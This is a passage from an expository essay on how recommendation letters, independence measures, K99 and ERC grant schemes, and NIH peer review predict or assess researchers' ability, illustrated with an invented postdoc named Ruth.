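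The researchers then looked for features of the second year, when students join a permanent laboratory, that predicted steady improvement. The odds of steady improvement were 4.2 times as high where students said that postdocs took part in laboratory discussions. For example, if 25 percent of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs stayed out of discussions, about 58 percent would do so where postdocs took part. Active senior students also predicted improvement from one year to the next, but nothing the heads of laboratories did was a significant predictor.

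This does not show that advisors are useless. The true figure for postdocs could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6 and 11, and more than half of the skill scores were missing by the fourth year. Good labs may also attract both talkative postdocs and promising students. And if nearly every lab head joins the lab's discussions, there is too little variation to reveal whether their participation has an effect.

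The study concerns who helps students learn, and nobody asked the postdocs to assess the students. But in interviews with 82 of the students, nearly half described postdocs as valued mentors, often because they gave hands-on instruction. Someone who teaches Ruth at the bench will see mistakes she has fixed by the time she meets her advisor. It would be easy to have postdocs rate the students they work with and check whether those ratings match the proposals better than the advisors' ratings do. Even without that evidence, an advisor would be sensible to ask the postdocs before writing a letter.

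### What letters for admission predict

Most research on recommendation letters concerns admission to graduate school, where the referees usually taught the applicant as an undergraduate or supervised her for a summer or a year. They have seen less of her work than a thesis advisor would have, but they also have less at stake.

Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) report the most encouraging results in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*. They studied all 280 students who entered a biomedical doctoral program at the University of North Carolina from 2008 to 2010. Alongside their letters, referees had rated each applicant on a five-step scale, with "exceptional" as the top grade and "outstanding" as the second. Of the 280 students, 251 had complete ratings from three referees.

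The 78 students with the best ratings, nearly all of whom had at least two "exceptional" grades out of three, published an average of 1.92 first-author papers from their doctoral work. The 62 students who averaged "outstanding" published 1.15. Test scores, college grades, months of earlier research experience and scores from half-hour interviews with the university's faculty did not predict publications. People who had watched the applicants do research evidently knew something about them that the interviewers could not learn in that time.

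The gap of about three-quarters of a paper is modest, given how widely students within each group varied. The number of papers also depends on the laboratory a student joins, and the program normally required one or two for graduation. The ratings did not predict who finished or how quickly. Because of the selection problem, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

*A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters generally correlated positively but weakly with grades, performance ratings, research productivity and other outcomes. Letters added little to what test scores and grades already predicted, apart from a small improvement in predicting whether a student would complete the degree. NeoAcademic notes that none of the paper's analyses covered more than 16 studies and that most covered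 five or six. The studies also had to turn each letter into a number, whereas admissions committees usually read letters and form an impression, so committees may learn less from letters than these correlations suggest.

*Forecasting Successful Economics Graduate Students* (Krueger and Wu, 1998; journal version 2000) followed one year's applicants to a leading economics department as far as their first jobs. Test scores, the committee's ratings and the identity of the referees all helped predict job placement, though with considerable uncertainty. Having a famous referee may be a sign of a strong student, but famous referees may also know more people on hiring committees.

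*What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) found that the admissions committee's evaluation predicted first-year grades and completion of the doctorate "but not job placement", according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does graduate school performance predict job placement?* (2007). This seems to contradict part of the previous result, but the two are compatible because the study covered only enrolled students, who probably differed less from one another than the whole pool of applicants did.

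*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) used more detailed data, on 6,320 applications to one leading economics program. It combined the referees' ratings and the language of their letters into a single score. Different referees often rated the same applicant very differently, but the score predicted which applicants from the first three years would become assistant professors at a top-ten department five or six years later. Among people who had attended similarly ranked doctoral programs, the score was still predictive but test scores no longer were. An undergraduate degree from one of a dozen elite universities was a stronger predictor than either the combined score or test scores.

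These findings are hard to reconcile with mentors doing no better than chance. One explanation is that letters and proposals measure different things. Hall and colleagues suspect that referees reserve "exceptional" for students who stay focused and optimistic when experiments keep failing, and Kuncel and colleagues say that finishing a degree depends largely on motivation. An advisor may be a fair judge of whether Ruth will keep going but a poor judge of how well she weighs alternative explanations. Averaging three referees' ratings also cancels out some of their individual errors. If so, a good letter is better evidence of persistence and general promise than of research judgment.

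### Letters for jobs, and who gets the strongest ones

When Ruth applies for a post, her main referee is the advisor who has supervised her for years and has the most to gain from placing her. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analyzed 6,366 letters of recommendation for 2,227 new economics and finance PhDs who applied to a large American policy institution. It measured each letter's length, counted words of high praise and words about effort, such as "diligent", and recorded whether the referee recommended the candidate to a "top" department.

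Hirtle and Kovner found that candidates with longer letters and a "top" recommendation were more likely to get a first job at a top-20 department and published more in leading journals within three years. This held after they controlled for the candidate's field and university and the referee's characteristics. Candidates whose letters used more words about effort had fewer publications.

The link with jobs is partly circular, because hiring committees act on these letters. Publications are better evidence, since journal referees don't see the letters. But a candidate who gets a post at a leading department because of her letter will probably have more research time and better-connected colleagues. Her advisor may also have known, when he wrote the letter, that a journal was about to accept her paper.

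Hirtle and Kovner also found that letters for Asian candidates were 25 to 40 percent less likely than letters for white candidates to contain a "top" recommendation. The gap remained when they compared candidates from similar programs and fields, and among graduates of the ten leading programs. It was not noticeably smaller when the referee was Asian.

For women the gap was 8 to 15 percent, much of it because female referees gave "top" recommendations less often to everyone, and female candidates were more likely to have female referees. An employer who treats every referee's superlatives as equivalent will therefore put women at a disadvantage, even if nobody thought less of their research.

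These gaps alone don't prove bias, because the candidates may have differed in ways that data on field and university don't capture. One check is to compare people with equally strong letters. If referees undersell Asian candidates, Asian candidates should on average be better than white candidates with equally strong letters, and should do better afterwards. Hirtle and Kovner found that, on some measures, women and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates did worse than others with similar letters. This is evidence against bias in the letters if the later outcomes are fair, but very weak evidence if hiring committees and journals share the referees' prejudices. An experiment in which referees assessed identical work under different names would be more conclusive.

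### How much a strong letter should change an employer's mind

Suppose 100 people apply for a postdoctoral post and 50 of them are ready to run their own project. Referees write strong letters for 90 percent of those who are ready and 70 percent of those who are not. That makes 45 strong letters for ready candidates and 35 for unready ones, so a strong letter raises the chance that a candidate is ready from 50 percent to 56 percent (45 out of 80).

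Suppose instead that referees are stricter and write strong letters for only 20 percent of the unready candidates. There are still 45 strong letters for ready candidates but only 10 for unready ones, so the chance that a candidate with a strong letter is ready rises to 82 percent (45 out of 55). Ruth's letter could be identical in both cases. How much it should count depends on what her advisor would have written about a weaker student, which the employer can't see.

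When referees praise freely, a lukewarm letter is more informative. In the first case, 20 candidates get a lukewarm letter and only 5 of them are ready, so such a letter cuts the chance that a candidate is ready from 50 percent to 25. Three strong letters from independent referees, written at the same inflated rates, raise the chance only to 68 percent, well below what one strong letter from a strict referee provides. The figure would be lower for referees from one department who have discussed the student, because their judgments are not independent.

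Employers can recover some of the lost information by paying attention to finer distinctions. The average rating in Hall and colleagues' data was slightly better than "outstanding", yet students who got mostly "exceptional" ratings did publish more. Knowing the referee also helps. Bai and colleagues found that economists who wrote for several applicants were less inclined to give everyone the top grade, and that their ratings rose more steeply with the applicants' test scores. Test scores are a poor measure of research ability, so this is better evidence that these referees distinguish between applicants than that they do so correctly. Relying on knowledge of the referee also puts students with less established advisors at a disadvantage, because an employer who has never read an advisor's other letters cannot tell how strict that advisor is.

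Advisors could also record their judgments during training. At the University of Louisville, mentors in clinical psychology rate each student's research competencies every semester, using a form called *Mentor Evaluation of Student Research Progress* (2024). A series of dated ratings is harder to embellish than a letter written from memory when the student needs a job. But students see the ratings, which may make mentors more lenient. Mentors also rate students against what is expected at their stage of training, so a second-year student could be rated highly and still be far from ready to work alone.

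Ruth's advisor can probably make his letter most useful by describing particular decisions she made. "Ruth is outstanding" could describe half the applicants. If he writes that she proposed the fresh-sample control before he had thought of it, and that she spent six weeks on a microscope she should have asked about on the first day, the employer learns something about her judgment and has some reason to believe the rest of the letter.

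## How does a postdoctoral researcher show independence from a supervisor?

Ruth gets the postdoctoral post and moves to another university, where a professor who develops catalysts for biofuels pays her from his grant. This stage has no final examination. Her contract runs out after three or four years, and if no university or funder has decided by then that she can run her own research, she has to find another temporary post or leave academia.

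Hiring committees and funders infer Ruth's independence from her record. They look for a research topic distinct from her supervisors', papers written without them, senior authorship, and funding won in her own name. All of these depend partly on things other than her judgment, such as who else worked on a paper and what her university allows postdocs to do.

### Senior authorship and money

In most disciplines, the first author of a paper has made a major contribution to it. In biomedical research, the last author is typically the senior researcher responsible for the whole project, according to *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021). Researchers tend to move from first author to last author as they get older. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that for 70 percent of the professors it studied, first-author papers made up a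 larger share of their publications in their first three years on the faculty than in the next three.

So most of them were still making this move after a university had hired them. A postdoc is rarely the last author, because that place usually goes to the professor who runs the laboratory. Last authorship is good evidence that somebody has already given a researcher authority, but weak evidence of whether a postdoc deserves it. Men were 15 to 30 percent more likely than women to be last author, so a committee that counts last authorships will tend to favor men.

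Grants have a similar drawback, since many universities don't let postdocs apply for large ones. Applying for grants may also discourage independence. The National Academies warned in 2005 that reviewers of biomedical grants wanted so much preliminary data that new investigators stuck to the systems they had used as postdocs. Ruth therefore has a reason to stay close to the professor's work if she wants a grant, even though leaving it would help her look independent.

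### Who deserves the credit for a joint paper

As with her thesis, outsiders can't easily tell how much of Ruth's joint work with the professor is hers. He may have chosen the questions and left her to run the experiments, or she may have brought her own questions and used his equipment. Committees therefore look for papers that the supervisor did not co-author.

In most sciences, postdoctoral researchers can no longer realistically show independence by working alone. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) found that the average number of co-authors had risen considerably over the decades. It also found that early-career researchers were publishing more than previous generations but were first author much less often.

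Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, point out that a researcher may have "borrowed" her publications and citations from an excellent team. They cite interviews with about 40 members of evaluation panels, who often mentioned independence as a criterion for academic jobs. But interviews with European Research Council panelists left it unclear how to measure independence. One method is to ask a research director what percentage of the effort came from the applicant, but like any other referee, he may flatter her or not know.

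Vague criteria also leave room for prejudice. Van den Besselaar and Sandström cite two Swedish studies in which evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had continued their supervisors' line of research.

### Measuring distance from the supervisor

As a more consistent alternative, van den Besselaar and Sandström propose using publication records to calculate a researcher's independence. Their indicator combines four numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far she has moved away from her doctoral supervisor.

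Two of the numbers come from a map of the researcher's co-authors, with a line between any two people who have published together. The supervisor's centrality (eigenvector centrality) is high if he has links to the best-connected people. His clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among his contacts who have also published with each other. If the researcher depends on him, he connects most of her co-authors, so his centrality is high and his clustering is low. If she has built her own network, he belongs to one tight group at its edge, so his centrality is low and his clustering is high.

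The third number is the share of her papers that he did not co-write. The fourth is the share of her research topics in which he has not been active. To identify topics, van den Besselaar and Sandström compare the reference lists of all the papers by either person. The similarity of two papers is the number of references they share, divided by the square root of the product of their reference counts. If one paper has 40 references, the other has 90, and they share 12, their similarity is 12 ÷ 60, or 0.2. An algorithm then groups similar papers into topics.

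The overall score is:

(1 − supervisor's centrality + supervisor's clustering + own papers + 2 × own topics) ÷ 4

Suppose Ruth has 15 papers by the end of her postdoc, nine of them without her thesis advisor, so her share of own papers is 0.6. Her papers cover five topics, two of which her advisor has never worked on, so her share of own topics is 0.4. Her advisor's centrality in her network is 0.3 and his clustering is 0.5. Her score is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.65.

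The table compares her with the four real scientists and engineers in the study. Research managers had considered all four very talented at the start of their careers. A and B worked in one specialty, and C and D in another.

| Researcher | Supervisor's centrality | Supervisor's clustering | Own papers | Own topics | Score | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Full professor |
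| A | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Full professor |
| Ruth (invented) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | |
| D | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Industry |
| B | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Industry |

In both pairs, the future professor had the higher independence score and the one who left had more citations. B had published about as much as A, but other researchers cited B's work far more often. A committee that relied on citations to predict who would become a professor would have been wrong both times.

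Two pairs are very thin evidence. The future professor would have the higher score in both a quarter of the time by luck alone. B and D may also have preferred industry. Even if the pattern holds in a larger sample, it may show only that hiring committees reward visible distance from a supervisor, not that independent researchers do better work. Van den Besselaar and Sandström call the study a proof of concept and say that a large sample is needed to test whether the score predicts success. *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022) reports that the score can be calculated on a large scale, but that identifying someone's doctoral supervisor isn't always easy.

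The formula has some problems. Van den Besselaar and Sandström double the number for own topics because it ranged only from 0 to 0.5, but it could in principle reach 1, which would allow a total score of 1.25. The score also doesn't work in fields where everyone signs every paper or where most people write alone. If Ruth's advisor follows her into a new topic, it may look like a shared topic rather than her own. The researchers deal with this by checking who published on the topic first.

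A more serious problem is that the score measures Ruth's distance from her thesis advisor, not from the professor she works for now. She may have written all nine of the papers that don't include her advisor with this professor, on questions he chose. She would then score 0.65 even though she had only exchanged one supervisor for another. Van den Besselaar and Sandström suggest repeating the calculation for every frequent co-author, which would reveal this.

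A researcher can move away from her advisor's work without showing good judgment. If her advisor's problem is still the best one available and Ruth has a good idea about it, she should probably stay with it, even though this will lower her independence score. She could also raise her score by moving to a worse problem that he has sensibly avoided.

### The European Research Council's test

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research for the European Union, offers Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million over five years to people who are setting up their own team or recently did so. In its rules for 2027, ERC (2026) says that applicants should have shown "evidence of the potential for research independence", for example with an important publication as main author or a publication without their doctoral supervisor.

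The ERC deliberately sets this bar low, since it asks for independence itself only at the next level, the Consolidator Grant. The first example doesn't require Ruth to have published without her advisor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström criticized an earlier version of the test because a supervisor who knows about it can leave his name off a paper. They also found applicants who listed papers written without their main supervisor but with a co-supervisor. Researcher D would have passed, because a quarter of D's papers had neither supervisor as a co-author, but all of those papers were on topics where a supervisor was already active.

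Most of the assessment comes later. A panel reads a five-page outline and the applicant's record, then invites up to 44 applicants to an interview. Applicants may explain their own role in up to ten publications or other outputs, and the panel must consider how far each applicant has moved towards independence. An interviewer can therefore ask Ruth why she chose her problem, as a thesis examiner would, although the panel is mainly judging the project.

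The university that will employ her must also sign a binding letter confirming that she will be independent if she wins the grant, according to ERC guidance on the 2026 rules. The letter protects her from a department head who wants to direct the work, but it is not evidence that she is ready for independence.

UKRO's *ERC Starting Grants*, a guide for British applicants, says the grants are for people who have done excellent supervised work and "are ready to work independently". From 2027, researchers can apply from the day after they defend their doctorate until ten years later. The eligibility window therefore no longer requires a postdoc, although someone who has just defended will be competing against people with up to ten more years of publications.

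### The K99/R00 award

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, has a more gradual scheme, the Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00). It is one of the few academic awards that end a researcher's supervision in planned steps, as hospitals do for trainee doctors.

Under the current NIH rules, an applicant must hold a supervised post, have no more than four years of postdoctoral research experience, and apply with a mentor. In the first phase, the K99, NIH pays for up to two years of supervised research and training, and she spends at least three-quarters of her time on it. In the second phase, the R00, NIH pays for up to three years of independent research, with a limit of $249,000 a year including her salary and the university's overheads.

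The application has to explain how the postdoc will separate her research from her mentor's. The mentor must say which parts of the project she can take with her and, where relevant, which materials. This addresses a common problem: a postdoc may leave with a good idea and then discover that her old laboratory intends to pursue it too, with more people. The mentor also evaluates her progress every year.

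NIH releases the R00 money only if a K99 holder has made satisfactory progress and found an independent faculty post, normally on the tenure track. In practice, universities therefore make much of the decision. An excellent researcher may never reach the R00 phase because there are few vacancies that year, even if nobody finds fault with her research.

NIH also disqualifies an applicant who is already independent. The evidence it lists for deciding this is all about her position and resources, not her judgment. Signs of dependence include having all her research paid for by someone else's grants, working entirely in someone else's space, and being unable to hire staff or apply for a major grant. Signs of independence include a full-time faculty post, money to start a laboratory, and her own space.

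A postdoctoral researcher can lose a K99 award, which is meant to prepare her for independence, by applying for an independent grant too early. NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute treats a K99 holder who applies for one during the award's first phase as already independent, and she has to give up the award.

### Habilitation

The habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate in Germany and several other European countries, is the closest thing to an examination at this stage. A German candidate typically submits a second, larger thesis or a set of published papers to a university faculty and gives a lecture to its members. If they approve, she may teach her subject at the university in her own right. Habilitation was traditionally the way to a professorship, but German universities now also hire junior professors without it. The qualification doesn't come with a job, and some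 people who pass never get a professorship.

France's version, the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, qualifies its holder to supervise doctoral students. The jury considers how original the candidate's work is, whether she can pursue a research strategy across a reasonably broad field, and whether she can supervise younger researchers. These criteria are sensible because a thesis shows that someone completed one project, usually with help, whereas a strategy across several projects requires choosing which to start and which to drop.

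Sweden has a comparable title, docent. Van den Besselaar and Sandström quote the 2014 instructions of the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm. A candidate could show independence if she had clearly been the senior figure in recent research and had followed her own consistent line of research since the dissertation. Supervising a doctoral student or guest researcher also counted.

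In these procedures, a faculty reviews a longer record than a grant panel usually does and assesses independence directly. But a researcher may need to have led projects and guided students for years before the faculty certifies that she can. The certificate therefore partly confirms what her colleagues have already let her do.

### What happens to K99 holders

Most people who get a K99 go on to a faculty post. In *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, Woitowich and colleagues estimate that roughly 89 percent move on to the R00 phase, although the average in their chart for 2008 to 2022 is 81.8 percent. They divided each year's R00 awards by the previous year's K99 awards, so the figure is approximate and doesn't follow individuals. About half of R00 holders later win an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent project.

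A commentary on the same analysis gives lower rates for 2007 to 2017, with 77 percent of white K99 holders, 76 percent of Asian holders and 60 percent of Black holders reaching the R00 phase. The rate for Black holders is based on only 25 people, 15 of whom reached the R00, so chance could account for much of the difference. The larger problem may be at the application stage, where 31 percent of white applicants but only 16 percent of Black applicants got a K99.

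The selection problem makes it hard to tell whether the award helped. According to reviewers of the analysis, NIH does not publish data on rejected applicants.

Figures for the National Cancer Institute, one part of NIH, show how many people who applied for a K99 or a more junior postdoctoral fellowship had won an R01 or an equivalent grant by the end of 2022.

| Group | Won an R01 or equivalent |
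|---|---|
| K99 holders | 66% |
| Rejected after the panel discussed the application | 32% |
| Rejected without discussion | 19% |
| Holders of the junior fellowship | 21% |

The gap between 66 and 32 percent in the first comparison is partly due to selection, since the K99 holders had better applications to begin with, and partly due to the award, which comes with money that makes them attractive to hire. We can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. Comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it would help, since their applications would have been nearly equally good.

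The award can't explain the gap between the two rejected groups, since neither received it. The panel's early opinion evidently predicted something about applicants' later success, and this may be because it reflected their ability. But applicants whom panels discussed also tended to come from institutions with more cancer funding, which could have helped them whatever their ability.

The K99 award did not shorten the average time to independence. Recipients won their first R01 or equivalent grant an average of ten years after their doctorate, as did rejected applicants whose applications panels had discussed and who eventually won such a grant.

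Some schemes shorten the supervised stage or remove it. The National Cancer Institute has a version of the K99 for postdocs who "do not require an extended period of mentored research training" (Stanford, *NIH NCI Pathway to Independence Award for Outstanding Early Stage Postdoctoral Researchers*). NIH's Early Independence Award lets a few people go straight from a doctorate to running their own research if an institution will host them.

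Reviewers picked out the award holders as exceptional, so even if most of them flourished without a postdoc, that would not show that postdocs are a waste of time. The fair comparison is with finalists who narrowly missed the award and did an ordinary postdoc. Even if the award holders clearly did better, that would show only that some people can safely skip the postdoc. It would not show whether anyone can identify such people among ordinary graduates.

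### Learned skill or borrowed reputation?

Ruth may later find it easier to publish in a leading journal as a senior author if her professor regularly publishes there. *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing* (Sekara, Deville and colleagues, 2018) found that scientists seldom appear as senior author in a top multidisciplinary journal unless they have published in it before. The effect was stronger in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences.

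Sekara and colleagues divide senior authors in the journal *PNAS* into three groups. Established authors have previously been senior author there, chaperoned authors have previously published there only as junior authors, and new authors have not published there before. In high-impact journals, papers by chaperoned authors had more impact on average than papers by new authors.

One explanation is that junior authors learn a skill. Ruth would see which results the professor thinks are worth sending to the journal, how he frames them, and how he answers hostile referees. Another is that she benefits from his reputation, because editors recognize her name or trust work from his circle.

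Newcomers' papers had less impact than chaperoned papers, which is evidence against the crudest form of favoritism. If editors accepted weaker papers from people they knew, newcomers would need stronger papers to get published, and those papers should then have more impact. However, scientists may also cite a paper because they know its author or her former professor, so reputation could raise the impact of chaperoned papers even if editors showed no favoritism.

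The difference between fields doesn't settle the question either. Biologists may have more practical skills to pass on, but by convention they also list the senior author last. When authors are listed alphabetically, as they often are in mathematics, being last doesn't indicate seniority, so any chaperone effect would be harder to detect.

*Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* seems to support the reputation explanation. At *Nature* journals, the share of articles written only by authors new to the journal fell by 1.3 to 2 percentage points a year as the journal aged, while the share by some groups of known authors rose. But this would happen to some extent even if editors never looked at authors' names, because everyone is new to a journal when it opens, and every issue adds to the number of people who have published there.

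Writing a paper with a top scientist early in a career also predicts later success. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019) looked at papers from the first three years of researchers' careers. Among junior researchers who were not in the top 10 percent on any of the study's measures of early advantage, 27.2 percent of those who had written a paper with a top scientist later became top scientists themselves, compared with 15.7 percent of the others. Such a paper made no difference for the juniors with the most advantages.

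Both explanations predict this pattern. A famous co-author's name helps most when a student has nothing else to recommend her, and she may also have the most to learn. A third possibility is that top scientists notice promising students before their records show it. In that case, the student may have gained neither skill nor reputation from the paper, and would have done well anyway.

A more informative test would follow chaperoned authors to a journal of similar standing where neither they nor their old supervisors had published. General research skill should still help them there, but editors' familiarity with their names should not. If their advantage disappeared, they would have learned at most what the first journal's editors like. Blind review, in which editors and referees don't know who wrote a paper, would test the role of names more directly.

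On present evidence, learning and the selection of good students probably account for part of the effect, but nobody knows how much. A committee considering Ruth should therefore give limited weight to a famous co-author and ask what she has done since they stopped working together. However, a postdoc applying for her first independent post is usually still working with that co-author.

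## How well does grant review pick out good research in advance?

Suppose a university appoints Ruth to its chemistry faculty. To run a laboratory, she needs a large grant in her own name, so she applies to NIH for an R01 to adapt her catalysts to making drug molecules. She has to convince reviewers that her experiments are worth funding before anyone has done them.

### From three reviewers to a funding line

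NIH gives the application to a study section, a panel of scientists who review proposals on one topic. About three of them are assigned to read it closely as primary, secondary and tertiary reviewers, with the primary reviewer having the most responsibility for it (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*). Before the panel meets, each writes comments and gives scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The most important is the overall impact score, an estimate of how likely the project is to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field.

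If the preliminary scores are poor, the panel normally sets the application aside without discussing it. Otherwise, the three assigned reviewers present their views and try to resolve their differences, and then the panel gives final scores, which NIH averages. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) reports that assigned reviewers tend to stick to their initial scores and that the other members follow them closely. The three reviewers' first readings therefore determine much of the outcome.

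NIH turns the average into a percentile, where lower is better. In the years the studies below cover, NIH funded proposals in order of score until the year's budget ran out, as Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* describes. The worst percentile that still got money was called the payline. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, put the payline at the 20th percentile or better in nearly all cases and at about the 10th in some institutes. Officials could make exceptions, and 13 percent of the R01 applications they funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the payline.

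### Judging the project and judging the person

NIH changed its review criteria for applications due on or after January 25, 2025. The table compares the rules for research grants with those for fellowships, which pay for supervised training. The grant rules come from NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, and the fellowship rules come from its *Changes to the Fellowship Review Criteria*.

| | Research grant | Fellowship |
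|---|---|---|
| Scored from 1 to 9 | Importance of the research; rigor and feasibility | Candidate's preparedness and potential; training plan; commitment of the sponsor and institution |
| Judged only as sufficient or not | Expertise of the investigator; resources of the institution | Nothing |

Reviewers of Ruth's R01 therefore decide whether she has the expertise to do this particular project, given her career stage, instead of scoring her as they used to. They must explain any gap they find, and may still consider her expertise in the overall impact score. NIH made the change so that a scientist's general reputation would count for less.

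Some grant schemes make independence an eligibility rule, but R01 reviewers don't score it. They see a sample of Ruth's research judgment in her proposal, and they assess whether her question matters, whether she has planned appropriate controls, and how she would deal with problems. A reviewer can notice that she has left out a fresh-sample control, but can't tell from the proposal whether she will stop in time if the project fails.

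Fellowship reviewers do judge the person, looking for creativity, curiosity, resourcefulness and drive. Part of their evidence is letters from referees, which have the usual weaknesses of such letters. Bridges Lab's *Review Criteria NRSA*, a laboratory's notes on more recent fellowship calls, adds the candidate's goals to the name of the first criterion. The overall score is meant to reflect how much the fellowship would improve the candidate's potential for a productive, independent research career. NIH's *Fellowship Panel Chair Orientation* tells chairs to step in if the sponsor's reputation starts to sway the discussion.

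### Whether reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed widely in how bad a score they gave for a given number of weaknesses.

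Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels. A member of one of these panels would have left the meeting thinking the group had found the right answer.

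However, the 25 applications were unusual because NIH had eventually funded all of them. Erosheva and colleagues argue that this could push measured agreement towards zero even if reviewers are fairly good judges. The reliability of a single reviewer is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Suppose those differences contribute 34 units of variance and everything else, such as reviewers' tastes and severity, contributes 66. Reliability is then 34 ÷ 100, or 0.34. Removing the weak proposals might reduce the real differences to 10 units without changing how reviewers judge, so the other 66 units would remain. Reliability would then fall to 10 ÷ 76, or 0.13.

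Erosheva and colleagues found the figure of 0.34 in a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications from 2014 to 2016, which included the weak ones. The figure for the average of three reviewers was 0.61, which is good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of applications, the estimate dropped to zero. They add that when each proposal has only two or three reviewers, the usual statistical methods can return exactly zero even if the true figure is higher.

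Their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect because they selected the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Among proposals with nearly equal averages, a high score from one reviewer must be offset by a low score from another, so selecting proposals this way removes some of the agreement. Pier and colleagues instead used applications that had passed a separate, earlier review.

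NIH had funded roughly the top 18 percent of applications. If quality and reviewers' errors are normally distributed, choosing that group by a separate set of three reviews would cut the variance in real quality by about half, from 34 units to 17. Single-reviewer reliability would then be 17 ÷ 83, or about 0.2, which is above the upper limit of 0.14 in the 95 percent confidence interval around Pier and colleagues' estimate of zero. This rough calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are equally large for good and bad proposals, which may well be false. The narrow range of quality explains much of the disagreement but perhaps not all of it.

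A larger experiment also found low agreement. Forscher and colleagues analyzed reviews that 412 scientists wrote of 48 R01 applications, half of which NIH had funded at the first attempt and half only after revision. Each application had about 26 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The reviewers worked alone instead of meeting as a panel. Since NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, the range of quality was again narrower than in a normal round.

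The reviewers were particularly inconsistent about significance, meaning whether the question is worth asking. It would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on that criterion. They agreed most about the investigator, possibly because publications and earlier grants are easy to count. Two reviewers who count the same papers will agree whether or not the count measures ability. NIH has stopped scoring the investigator, the criterion on which reviewers agreed most, and its reason is sensible.

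Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a European program for researchers' training and mobility, found very high agreement between reviewers even before they met. But choosing different reviewers may not raise agreement much. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that experts agreed with each other no more than non-experts did. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly weak relationships between agreement and reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

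### What more reviewers would achieve

A funder can get a more consistent verdict from inconsistent reviewers by averaging more of them. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It works because the reviewers all score the same proposal, so averaging their scores preserves real differences between proposals while individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose real differences contribute 1 unit of variance to a single reviewer's scores and errors contribute 4. Reliability is the share of total variance that comes from real differences, here 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the error variance to 4 ÷ 3 and raises reliability to 0.43. With sixteen reviewers, the error variance is 4 ÷ 16 and reliability is 0.80.

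Reliability is also the expected correlation between the scores of two separate panels of the same size. If two panels each chose 20 of the same 100 applications at random, they would have about 4 choices in common. If they chose by score, and scores were normally distributed, two panels of three reviewers would share about 8 choices, and two panels of sixteen about 13. Even with more than five times as many reviews, about a third of the applications one panel chose would have been rejected by the other.

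The table compares some published estimates. The three-reviewer figures for Austria and Australia and the single-reviewer figure for the 48 NIH applications are calculated with the formula.

| Applications | Range of quality | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 72 | All submissions | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| NIH, 2,076 | All submissions | 0.34 | 0.61 |
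| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 | All submissions | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Australian Research Council, 2,331 | Top 78 percent | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| NIH, 48 | Eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| NIH, 25 | Eventually funded | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimates fall as the range of proposals narrows, as Erosheva and colleagues would predict. Three reviewers sort the full set of submitted proposals fairly well, but they do much less well at choosing among those good enough to fund, which is the harder part of their job when money is short.

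The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose only half of the 1 unit of variance the reviewers share comes from quality, and the other half comes from a common prejudice, such as a liking for fashionable methods. The formula still gives 0.80 for sixteen reviewers, because a shared prejudice raises agreement just as shared insight does. But only 0.40 of the variance in their average score reflects quality, and adding reviewers can never raise that share above half. People overseeing AI researchers would face the same problem to the extent that they act like a funding body.

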